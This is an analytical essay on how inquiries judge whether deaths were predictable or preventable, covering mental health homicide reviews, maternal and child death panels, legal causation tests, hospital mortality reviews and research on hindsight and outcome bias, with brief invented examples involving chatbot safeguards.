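Care may have improved, leaving later panels with fewer failings to find, but not by enough to explain the change. The legal team of the public inquiry into the 2023 Nottingham attacks reviewed 528 cases spanning three decades and found failures of risk assessment in 467 of them (Nottingham Inquiry, *Mental Health Related Homicides*, 2026). Even if the other 61 all came from the later period, most of the later reports would still describe such failures. The team stressed that a failing need not have caused the death, and panels have often found failings without concluding that they did. When Niche reviewed nine of its own investigations, it reported that none of the homicides was considered preventable, although the investigations had identified poor assessment, poor care planning and neglect of relatives' concerns.

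The two sets of reports may also cover different kinds of case. Only five of the older reports date from before 1994, when inquiries became mandatory, and many of the inquiries that began after that had still not published by 1997. If the most scandalous cases were published first, 65% is too high for the period. But the later reports are a selection too. A companion paper, *Mental health homicide inquiries in England 2010* (Deshpande, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025), gives figures of roughly 12 published inquiries a year and more than 50 homicides a year by patients. The Nottingham Inquiry team thought published reports might over-represent cases with more prominent failures. Selection would explain the fall only if this bias was much stronger in the 1990s, and nobody seems to have measured it.

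A change in the test for preventability is the most likely main cause of the fall. The older panels often asked, in effect, whether a reasonable standard of care would have kept the patient well. If they had required the violence itself to be predictable, only nine of the 40 homicides (22.5%) would still have counted as preventable. A narrower test could produce a fall of this size without any change in the cases. But it can't explain the whole fall, because later panels still called some unpredictable killings preventable.

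The firms that investigate mental health homicides had begun to notice that their own definitions affected their findings. *An independent review of the Independent Investigations for Mental Health Homicides* (McCallion and Farrimond, 2019) quotes a 2017 paper in which Niche, one of these firms, described the legalistic question as one about "that person on that day". Niche was not surprised that such a narrow definition rarely led to a finding that a homicide was predictable or preventable.

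McCallion and Farrimond also found that each investigating firm used its own definitions. Two companies carried out 100 of the 162 investigations, according to the companion paper by Deshpande and colleagues, so the habits of one or two firms could shift the national figure considerably. It is hard to conclude more than this because 122 of the 130 panels that commented never defined their terms.

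### The arithmetic of rare events

Panels may find few homicides predictable simply because homicide is so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mental health service has 100,000 patients, 10 of whom will kill someone. The service has a test that flags 80% of those who will kill (80% sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who will not (80% specificity).

- Of the 10 who will kill, the test flags 8 (0.8 × 10) and misses 2.
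- Of the 99,990 who will not, it flags 19,998 (0.2 × 99,990).
- It flags 20,006 people in all, so the chance that a flagged patient will kill is 8 in 20,006, or about 1 in 2,500.

The test is informative, because a flagged patient is four times as likely to kill as the average patient. But the average risk is only 1 in 10,000, so a flagged patient's risk is still only about 1 in 2,500. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, and roughly 1 in 126 flagged patients would kill. For half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only eight of the 99,990 patients who would not kill, which requires a specificity above 99.99%. According to Deshpande and colleagues, tools for assessing the risk of violence generally have low predictive value in ordinary psychiatric settings.

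Whether a risk of 1 in 2,500 justifies action depends on the action. It may justify an extra telephone call to each flagged patient, but it hardly justifies locking up 20,006 people to stop eight. Munro and Rumgay separate estimating the risk from choosing the threshold for action, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. They compare this to the courts, which require more certainty for a criminal conviction than for a civil judgment. A panel that calls a death predictable should therefore name the action that the risk justified.

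Lowering the threshold also causes harm. Munro and Rumgay describe how public anger over children's deaths pushed British child protection services to investigate families on weaker and weaker suspicion. The investigations distressed many families, abusive or not, and used up money and staff needed for other work, including helping the children the services had identified as at risk. An AI provider that screens users' conversations faces the same trade-off when it sets its referral threshold.

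The arithmetic matters less when the predicted event is common or when there is specific evidence about one person. Relapse is much more common than homicide among people with severe mental illness, so a service can plan for it without thousands of false alarms for every correct one. If one of the 20,006 people with a high score names a victim and starts to prepare an attack, staff who know about the threat have much better grounds for action than any screening test could give them.

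### Should panels give these verdicts at all?

Deshpande and colleagues recommend that NHS England stop requiring panels to comment on predictability and preventability. If it keeps the requirement, they want it to provide definitions and thresholds. Their case for dropping the verdicts rests on four premises that they state and a fifth that they need:

1. Panels do not share a meaning for the two words, and do not say how sure they must be before using them.
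2. Nobody can reliably predict that a particular patient will kill, so a panel that calls a homicide predictable assumes an ability that clinicians do not have.
3. A panel cannot show that a particular failing caused a death. Panels have tended to pick out omissions close to the killing and arrange them in a single chain of cause and effect, without spelling out the counterfactual.
4. The verdicts carry great weight. The media often quote them, they affect policy, and the staff whom a panel criticises have no right of reply or appeal.
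5. Panels can learn what they need to learn without giving either verdict.

The premise about shared meaning is true, but it is at least as good a reason to define the words as to drop them. The premise about prediction is right about screening a whole caseload, but weaker where staff had specific evidence about one patient. Parents can have such evidence too, as the Southport attacker's parents did in the week before the attack. The premise about prediction also relies on "predictable" meaning that someone could have foreseen a killing, when the usual definition requires only a risk high enough to act on.

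The premise about causation is harder to answer. Only one of the 162 inquiries in the companion paper asserted a "direct causal link" between the patient's care, his relapse and the killing, and none explained how it had chosen its causes. But a panel that writes "not preventable" is also making an unproven claim about what would have happened otherwise. Evidence that cannot show an action would have worked often cannot show that it would have failed either, and panels have been much readier to give the reassuring verdict.

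Bereaved families have their own objection to how panels use these words. In 2007 a psychotic man killed Julian Hendy's father, days after the man's own family had raised serious concerns with mental health services. Hendy later founded Hundred Families, a charity that supports people bereaved in this way. He largely agrees with the psychiatrists about prediction. In his evidence to the Nottingham Inquiry, *Final Witness Statement of Julian Hendy* (2025), he wrote that he knew of no psychiatrist who could foresee that a patient would do serious harm and when.

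Hendy concludes instead that risk assessment should mean finding out what happened when the patient was unwell before and planning for the next time. It is "not about predicting when such harm or violence will occur". On this view, a service can fail badly even if it missed no sign of an imminent killing, and a panel that looks only for such signs will excuse it. Hendy had earlier compared the definitions that three investigating firms used and, according to McCallion and Farrimond, found them too narrow.

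He also objects to the word "rare", because he counts 100 to 120 such killings a year in the United Kingdom. His count is wider than the official one and includes killers who had no recent contact with specialist services. The dispute is partly about what "rare" means. Two deaths a week is a large number, but the proportion of patients who kill, which is what matters for prediction, is very small on either count.

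Families want accountability as well as lessons, and a verdict is one of the few parts of a long report that answers their question directly, but it answers poorly if it is badly defined. Niche acknowledged, in a paper quoted by McCallion and Farrimond, that strict legal definitions were not satisfying families. A family can read 100 pages of failings and then learn that the death was not preventable, with no explanation of what the panel would have needed to find to call it preventable.

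NHS England commissioned McCallion and Farrimond to review 57 of these investigations. They recommended either a national standard definition or an end to the requirement. According to its web page on the review, NHS England accepted the findings and drew up an action plan. Six years after the review came out, Deshpande and colleagues still could not find an official definition.

NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) replaced the 2015 rules that required homicide investigators to ask whether anyone could have predicted or prevented the death. Under the new framework, hospitals investigate ordinary safety incidents to learn from them, and must not try to "determine preventability". Three years later, Deshpande and colleagues nevertheless described the requirement for homicide inquiries as still in force.

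Early experience with the framework suggests that investigators may not be able to leave out the question of whether a death was avoidable. The law firm Mills & Reeve reported in 2026 that coroners had complained of "inadequate" safety reports from hospitals. A coroner has to establish how someone died, and a report that avoids questions of cause is of limited help. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, also found in *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* that coroners' expectations can influence how an organisation chooses to respond to an incident. If safety investigators don't ask whether the death was avoidable, a coroner or a civil court has to.

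Keeping the verdicts and defining them seems better, provided that panels may also answer that they cannot tell. A workable definition would require a panel to state the event, the date from which it is judging, what staff knew or should have found out by then, what they could have done, and how likely that was to work. The panel in Norman Dunn's case could then have written that his relapse was predictable, because other people had already noticed it, but that his violence was not. It could also have written that admitting him to hospital would very probably have saved his mother.

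## How likely it must be that another action would have averted the harm

To decide whether a death was preventable, a panel compares what happened with an imagined version of events in which one specific thing is different. Everything before that point stays the same, and afterwards people act as they probably would have, not as they should have. Suppose a nurse heard a patient threaten his brother and did not call the police. If she had called, the police would have been as short-staffed as they really were that night, and they might still have arrived too late. The panel has to estimate how likely it is that the brother would have lived.

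Panels judge prevention more likely if they imagine many things changing at once, as Fulford did in the Southport case when he imagined a better system from December 2019 onwards. A single telephone call in 2020 would probably have been much less likely to prevent the harm.

The estimated probability that another action would have averted the harm is rarely close to 0% or 100%, so the verdict also depends on how high a probability the panel requires. The mental health homicide inquiries did not state what they required. Some other reviewers and the courts do, and their requirements are very different.

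### "Some chance", modifiable factors and "more likely than not"

In the United States, state committees review deaths during pregnancy or within a year of its end. Under guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal health agency, a committee calls a death preventable if there was "at least some chance of the death being averted" by one or more reasonable changes in what the patient, her family, her doctors, the hospital or the wider community did. The CDC reported that committees in 36 states judged 84% of pregnancy-related deaths from 2017 to 2019 preventable. A death counts towards the 84% whether better care would have given the woman a 10% or a 90% chance of survival, so the figure is not the share of women who would have lived with better care, although people often read it that way.

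Child death panels in England look for modifiable factors, a test concerned with future deaths. The National Child Mortality Database's *Child Death Review Data Release* (2025) defines a factor as modifiable only if "nationally or locally achievable interventions" could change it. Panels found at least one such factor in 48% of the 3,515 reviews they completed in the year to March 2025.

A review panel can record a modifiable factor that has only a weak connection to the death. The National Child Mortality Database's *Most common modifiable factors* (2025) lists the ten that panels recorded most often in reviews of babies' deaths over two years. The most common was a high body mass index in the mother, recorded in 11% of reviews, followed by smoking in the household, at 10%. The list also includes delays in treatment and staff not following an available guideline. A delay in treatment may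 have decided whether one baby lived, whereas a mother's weight only makes a death somewhat more likely.

Suppose, using invented figures, that smoking in the home raises a baby's risk of a certain kind of death from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Of 10,000 babies in smoking households, three die, and two of them would have died anyway. If a panel knows nothing else about one of these three babies, there is a one in three chance that a smoke-free home would have saved that baby. That chance would be "more likely than not" only if smoking more than doubled the risk. The panel is still right to record smoking as a factor, because persuading parents to stop would save one baby in every 10,000 such households.

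The share of reviews with a modifiable factor depends heavily on the kind of death. It was 84% for deaths from deliberate injury, abuse or neglect and 71% for deaths from accidents and other external causes. It was 87% in the National Child Mortality Database's *Child drowning deaths*, where common factors included poor supervision and missing or hidden warning signs. The share also varied by region, from 38% to 64%, and the North Central London Child Death Overview Panel reported only 23.1% over five years. Part of this variation must arise because children die of different causes in different places. Panels probably also disagree about which interventions are "achievable", since the definition does not specify how much money or political effort an intervention may take.

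English civil courts require much more. A claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's breach of duty. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have become disabled even with prompt treatment. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to compensate him for losing a 25% chance of avoiding the disability. A committee using the American maternal standard would have called it preventable.

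Coroners in England and Wales also work on the balance of probabilities, but they ask whether an act or omission contributed more than minimally to the death, which is easier to show than that the person would otherwise have lived. In 2009 the Court of Appeal held in *Lewis* that, where the state may have breached its duty to protect life, a coroner may, but need not, also ask the jury about failings that only possibly contributed. Nobody can compare coroners' findings with the 84% or the 48%, because the official figures have no category for preventable deaths. The Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025 England and Wales* counts 147,814 deaths reported to coroners in 2025 and lists conclusions such as accident, suicide and natural causes.

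The same case can pass one of these tests and fail another. In an invented example, a 17-year-old dies of an infection a week after giving birth, after her treatment started late. Of every 100 patients like her, 40 survive if treated on time and 15 if treated late. So of 100 patients treated late, 85 die, and 25 of those would have lived with prompt treatment, assuming earlier treatment never does harm. The chance that prompt treatment would have saved her is therefore 25 in 85, or 29%. The table compares her case with two variations.

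| Invented case | Chance she would have lived | Some chance, by a reasonable change? | Modifiable factor? | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital starts treatment late; prompt treatment saves 40 in 100 | 29% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hospital starts treatment late; prompt treatment saves 80 in 100 | 76% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tree falls and blocks the ambulance, so treatment starts late; prompt treatment saves 80 in 100 | 76% | No | No | Yes |

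The case of the fallen tree shows that the civil test differs from the other two in more than strictness. The delay probably caused the girl's death, but no reasonable change would have removed that tree in time, and no achievable programme would stop trees falling in front of ambulances. A court would accept that the delay caused her death but dismiss the claim because nobody was at fault.

Statisticians use similar words in yet another sense. The Office for National Statistics' *Avoidable mortality in England and Wales* counts deaths under the age of 75 from causes that timely healthcare or public health measures can generally avert. In 2025 these made up 20.7% of all deaths in England, according to EconoTimes' *England Records Lowest Avoidable Death Rate Despite Wide Deprivation Gap* (2026). Statisticians classify these deaths by cause, without assessing whether anyone could have saved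 a particular person.

### Doctors' ratings of hospital deaths

The best evidence on how these thresholds affect verdicts comes from hospitals, where researchers have asked several doctors to judge the same deaths. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. *How many deaths are due to medical error* points out that the studies behind that estimate had not defined a preventable event or formally tested whether reviewers' judgments were reliable.

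Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested this in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001). Trained physicians read the notes of 111 patients who had died in seven veterans' hospitals, excluding those admitted only for comfort care. They wrote 383 reviews, so many deaths had more than one. Each reviewer rated whether better care would have prevented the death, on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", and estimated the percentage chance that the patient would have survived with optimal care.

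They rated 22.7% of the deaths at least possibly preventable, but only 6% probably or definitely preventable. The lower threshold alone makes the figure almost four times as large. The distinction is easily lost in reporting. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* described the 22.7% as deaths that optimal care "could have" prevented, which readers could take to mean "would have".

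Reviewers of the same death often disagreed. Hayward and Hofer found a reliability of 0.34 for the combined ratings of two reviewers, on a scale where 0 means the ratings are pure noise and 1 means they reflect only real differences between the cases.

Hayward and Hofer then asked how long the patients would have lived. Many were already very ill, and a patient who was saved might have died of the same disease days later. After accounting for each patient's three-month outlook and correcting for variation in the ratings, they estimated that optimal care would have given only 0.5% of the patients three more months of life in good cognitive health. The fall from 6% to 0.5% reflects both short life expectancy and the statistical correction, though it is often attributed to life expectancy alone.

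Newspapers used the study to replace the Institute of Medicine's figures with 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. A critique in APSF (2001), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, called it "ethically indefensible" to discount an error because the patient would soon have died. It also pointed out that the 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier Harvard study, so the two studies agreed until Hayward and Hofer changed what counted as saving someone. The ethical objection is right about errors, since a dying patient is owed the same care as anyone else. It does not show that the 0.5% is wrong, because that figure concerns how long patients would have lived. A panel that calls a death preventable should therefore say how long the person would probably have lived.

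In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016), Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues returned to the American reviews and added 653 reviews of 191 patients over 65 who had died in British hospitals after admission for breathing problems. The reviewers had used both a percentage and a five-point scale, so their ratings can be used to compare the results when the same people apply different thresholds to the same files.

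| Threshold | British ratings | American ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Any chance above 0% that the death was preventable | 82% | 65% |
| Probably or definitely preventable | 9% | 9% |
| Probably or definitely preventable, after removing reviewers' inconsistency | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The British figure of 82% is close to the 84% for American maternal deaths, although one group is older people with failing lungs and the other is mostly young women. Maternal deaths are probably easier to prevent, but a share above 80% under a "some chance" standard is weak evidence of this, since reviewers will give almost any death a chance above zero of having been preventable.

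Inconsistency in reviewers' estimates could help explain the drop from 9% to under 1%. Suppose, with invented figures, that every patient in a hospital really had a 15% chance of being saved, and that reviewers' estimates scatter widely around that number. A few estimates will land above 50% by chance, and a study that counts them will report some "probably preventable" deaths where there are none. Real deaths do differ in how preventable they were, but Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between the cases. The rest came from some reviewers being harsher than others and from inconsistency between one review and the next.

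Averaging several independent reviews reduces this noise. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviews has reliability *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.25, averaging three reviews gives a reliability of only 0.5, and it takes twelve to reach 0.8, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues thought necessary for a verdict on one death. Ordinary death reviews do not have twelve independent reviewers, and having a small panel discuss the case may not help much. Hofer and others reported in 2000 that discussion between reviewers did not make their judgments of hospital care more reliable.

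Later hospital studies have found a similar pattern. In Hogan and colleagues (2012), doctors reviewed 1,000 deaths in ten English hospitals and judged that 5.2% had at least a 50% chance of being preventable. Most of those patients were frail and had less than a year to live. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, noted that earlier estimates ranged from 6% to 27% of hospital deaths. In 2018, *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reported that members of a hospital committee agreed well on whether treatment had harmed a patient who died, but only fairly well on whether the harm was preventable. So reviewers seem better at establishing what went wrong than at judging what would have happened otherwise.

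This matters most when someone wants a verdict on one case. The British government once planned to rank English hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, argued that the plan was unsuitable, partly because reviewers may not be able to identify any one death as avoidable. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues would go further and ask reviewers only how good the care was, not how likely it was that the death could have been prevented. They think the probability ratings can roughly order cases from less to more preventable, but that nobody has shown that a rating of 60% corresponds to a real chance of 60%.

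That would suit a hospital tracking its own performance, but it would leave a family without an answer about their relative. A panel can still give an honest answer if it avoids false precision. It could ask each member to write down an estimate before any discussion, then publish the range. If the estimates ran from 10% to 70%, the family would learn that the panel does not know, which is more useful than being told only "not preventable".

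### Several small chances

In many cases, several people could each have tried to avert the harm, but each would probably have failed alone. In an invented example, a school, a doctor and a social worker would each have had a 20% chance of averting a young man's death if they had acted. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three would have failed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the chance that at least one would have succeeded is 49%. A fourth person with a 20% chance would raise this to 59%. It would then be more likely than not that the death could have been prevented, even though no one person had more than a 20% chance of preventing it.

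But the chances are often not independent. Suppose all four people could only have offered help, and there was a 25% chance the young man would have accepted any. If he was willing, each offer had an 80% chance of working. Each offer alone still had a 20% chance of working (0.25 × 0.8), but more offers would have added very little, because they would all have failed if he was unwilling.

| Number of chances missed | Total if independent | Total if all depend on his accepting help |
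|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 49% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 59% | 25% |

The total cannot exceed 25%, no matter how many services were involved. A panel that adds up missed opportunities without asking what they had in common can therefore more than double its estimate.

In the Southport case, the attacker refused to see his family support worker on most of her visits, and he might well have refused a worker from another service too. Arresting him after the incident on the bus, however, would not have required his cooperation. In the invented case, adding a fifth chance that had a 20% probability of success and did not need the young man's consent would raise the total from 25% to 40%, far more than a fifth offer of help would.

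Agencies can also fail together because they share a mistake. If four services all rely on one record that wrongly describes someone as low risk, their lapses stem mostly from the same error. The panel should then estimate what all four services would have done if the record had been correct. Correcting the record could have been more likely to prevent the harm than fixing any one service's lapse alone.

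Combined chances also complicate responsibility. If four services each had an independent 20% chance of averting a death, the chance that at least one would have done so is about 59%. A panel should report both that the services together would probably have averted the death and that each alone probably would not have. If it reports only the combined figure, readers may blame each service for a death that it had an 80% chance of failing to prevent, but if it considers the services only one at a time, it will clear all four.

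### Why panels fix on the last event

Deshpande and colleagues criticised homicide inquiries for their habit of picking out omissions close to the killing. People with nothing at stake have the same habit. The psychologists Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram (1990) asked people to imagine that two players each toss a coin, and that both win $1,000 if the coins match. The first player tosses heads and the second tosses tails, so neither wins. Most people found it easier to imagine the second toss coming out differently, and expected the second player to feel more guilt, even though the two tosses mattered equally. People seem to treat the first toss as settled by the time of the second.

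A panel reading a chronology similarly sees a school exclusion four years earlier as background and an unreturned telephone call on the last afternoon as what went wrong.

It also makes sense to look closely at the end of the sequence of events, when the danger was usually more specific and fewer other things had to go right. In a hypothetical case where an early referral could have averted a death only if five further steps each succeeded, and each had an 80% chance, the referral had about a 33% chance of averting the death, while a single last step had an 80% chance. But sometimes the person who acts last has the fewest options. A police officer who arrives in the final minutes may have almost no chance of averting a death that a doctor could easily have averted a year before.

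The focus on the last event also encourages panels to reason backwards from effect to cause. Deshpande questions whether a link between cause and effect still holds when an inquiry works back from the outcome (*Inferring Causality in Mental Health Homicide Inquiries*, notice for a Maudsley Philosophy Group talk, 2026). An inquiry that starts from a killing may well find a poor risk assessment shortly before it, but almost none of the poor risk assessments in the country are followed by a killing. Finding a poor assessment before a killing therefore does not show how many killings better assessments would avert.

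A panel can ask the same questions at every decision point in its merged timeline, starting with the earliest: what would this person have had to do differently, what else would then have had to happen, and how likely was all of it together? The final conversation with a chatbot will attract attention for the same reasons as a final telephone call, and more of it, because investigators can read every word. But a change to the system months earlier may have had a better chance of averting the harm.

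### When the person could have found another way

Some actions would have closed off only one route to the harm. If a shop had refused to sell a weapon, or a chatbot had declined to answer a question, a determined person might have gone elsewhere. The chance that such an action would have averted the harm is the chance that it would have closed that route, multiplied by the chance that the person would not then have succeeded by another route.

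Suppose, again with invented figures, that a man planning an attack asks a chatbot for advice, and that a better safeguard would have had a 90% chance of refusing him. If there was a 30% chance that he would then have given up, the safeguard had a 27% chance of averting the attack (0.9 × 0.3). That meets the "some chance" test but not the "more likely than not" test. The missing safeguard is also a modifiable factor if refusals make attacks rarer across many users. If there was instead a 70% chance that he would have given up, the chance of averting the attack rises to 63%, and the case passes all three tests. The verdict therefore depends on how determined he was, even though the provider's safeguard is equally poor in both versions.

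Most people who are prevented from taking their own lives in one way do not go on to do so in another. Richard Seiden (1978) followed up 515 people whom others had stopped from taking their own lives at one site in the United States. More than nine in ten were still alive years later or had died of natural causes. Some may have been less determined than those whom nobody stopped, or may have received help afterwards. Even so, the result fits the wider evidence that restricting access to the means of suicide saves lives. A panel should not dismiss such a measure merely because other means existed.

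That evidence is hard to apply to planned attacks on other people. Someone who has spent months preparing may already have several ways to carry out the attack. The Southport attacker, for example, had another knife besides the machete. A panel needs evidence about the particular person, such as whether they had looked for alternatives, whether earlier obstacles had put them off, and how much time they had.

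A panel must also decide what counts as averting the harm. If the Southport attacker had had no weapon on 29 July 2024, the children at that dance class would probably have lived, but he might have attacked other people later. The attack on the class would then have been preventable, though perhaps he could not have been stopped from ever attacking anyone. A delay can matter a great deal because it gives parents or police more time to notice the danger, but a panel that counts a delay as prevention should say so and indicate how long the delay would have been.

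Unlike closing one route, calling the police can lead to an arrest, which can stop someone whichever route he would have tried next. In the invented chatbot case, if a report to the police had a 40% chance of leading to an arrest that stopped him, it was more likely to prevent the harm than the safeguard, which had a 27% chance, even though the safeguard was far more likely to work as designed. Investigators may be able to estimate the 90% chance that the safeguard would have worked as designed by repeating the conversation with the chatbot, but they can only infer the 30% chance that this would have stopped the man from what he did and said.

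## How knowing the outcome distorts judgment, and what reduces the distortion

Panels judge risks and chances of prevention after learning that someone died, which can distort their judgment in two ways. Suppose a doctor sends a patient home because she puts his chance of dying within a week at 2%, the right estimate given everything she could have known. He dies three days later. Knowing this, a reviewer might think the signs pointed to a 20% risk, which is hindsight bias, or accept the 2% but rate her decision as worse than if the patient had lived, which is outcome bias.

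Hindsight bias mostly affects judgments of how predictable the harm was, while outcome bias mostly affects judgments of people's conduct. A panel can correct one bias without correcting the other. For example, a reviewer might accept from good statistics on similar patients that the risk was 2%, but could still blame the doctor because this patient died.

### The founding experiments on hindsight bias

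*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true. For three of those groups, that ending was false.

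Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 reported endings in all. People told that an ending had happened rated it more likely than people told no ending did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and this held for all 24. The less likely an ending had seemed beforehand, the more the report multiplied its perceived odds, which is worrying for reviews of rare events such as homicides.

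The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won thought this very relevant, but those who believed the Gurkhas had won did not.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than people who did not know it. In a third experiment, students guessed how people who didn't know the ending had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither gap was significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment.

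Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. A colleague who tells a panel that she feared serious harm all along may therefore be sincere but mistaken about what she thought at the time.

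Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists a clear success with 890 people in 2021 and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. But the evidence for hindsight bias includes far more than these three studies. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size when the two results are converted to a common scale.

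If people's estimates follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it would. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for other material, so the bias in real cases is probably a little smaller than the average. But even a modest shift can change many verdicts if the evidence is close to the threshold for blame.

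### A precaution judged before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether knowing the outcome distorts judgment, using 76 Stanford students. Each watched slides and heard about half an hour of recorded testimony on whether a city should pay someone to watch its new drawbridge in winter. Ice or loose boats might lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge.

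The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000. Under a common legal test, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The city therefore needed an operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

One group of students acted as a planning committee before any flood had happened. Another acted as jurors after the city had decided not to have an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The jurors were instructed to judge the probability of a flood from what the city knew when it decided. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also reminded them that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently.

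| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jurors with extra warnings | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most jurors found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the committee members would have made. The experiment was small, and a trial, unlike a planning meeting, may encourage people to look for someone to blame. Some jurors may also have decided whether the city should pay, then picked a probability to match. Jurors who found against the city gave an average estimate of 17.8%, close to the 15.9% given by committee members who wanted an operator. Members of a real panel face the same temptation to justify a conclusion they have already reached, because they write their reasons after seeing the damage.

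### Identical care with different endings

The term "outcome bias" comes from Baron and Hershey (1988), who asked people to rate others' decisions about medical treatment and gambling. The raters had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they rated the thinking as better when things turned out well, although those who were asked said outcomes should not count. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the effect again.

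Knowing the outcome distorts the judgment of experienced professionals too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of each case and did not know the purpose of the study.

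Changing the injury in a case from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points. The reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases. PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a summary on an American government website, presents this as a finding about preventability, but the anaesthetists judged only whether the care was appropriate, not whether the injury could have been prevented.

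A Dutch study measured both biases in the same doctors. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent four emergency cases to 191 doctors. Each case came with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, assigned at random for each doctor. The doctors judged whether the care was adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. The table gives the results for three of the cases.

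| Case | Judgment | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | Care was adequate | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| | Average estimated risk | 32.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Injury, below-average care | Care was adequate | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| | Average estimated risk | 43.5% | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain, poor care | Care was adequate | 5% | 8% | 24% |
| | Average estimated risk | 62.2% | 49.2% | 38.2% |

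The outcome made no difference in the fourth case, in which a headache was treated excellently. Very good care seems to protect a doctor from unfair blame, but most care that reaches a review panel is not so clearly good. Years of experience did not affect the ratings.

In the chest pain case, the bias worked in the other direction. Only 8% of doctors who did not know the outcome thought the care adequate, but the figure tripled when they learned that the patient had done well. In a British study described in Patient Safety Learning's *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality* (2019), doctors reading case notes were likewise sometimes much harsher about identical care if the patient died. It warned that reviewers may miss errors when the patient survives.

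People who investigate incidents for a living are less affected by knowing the outcome, but they are still affected. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 212 people: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare workers and 41 experts in patient safety. Each read about three hospital incidents and what an investigation had found. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which outcome.

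On a five-point scale, the average rating of staff responsibility rose slightly, from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. More people also chose to punish staff when the patient died. Among the experts, the number who recommended something punitive rose from 6 to 10 of 41, but 41 people are too few for a precise estimate. Averaged over all three levels of harm, experts held staff less responsible than the public did.

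Participants rated the incident's avoidability at about 4 out of 5 whatever the harm. But they all knew that something had gone wrong, and no group judged the same events without knowing this. The study therefore could not measure how much knowing this had raised their ratings, and the steady ratings don't show that judgments of preventability are free from bias.

### Why telling panels to ignore the outcome does little

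A reminder from the chair to disregard what happened will probably do little to reduce hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students barely changed their answers when given that instruction, and a stronger one from a judge worked no better on Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors. Kamin and Rachlinski also list earlier failed attempts, in which researchers urged people to try harder, warned them about the bias or paid them for unbiased answers. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not, on average, report less of it than other studies. That average combines effective and ineffective methods, so it does not show that every method fails.

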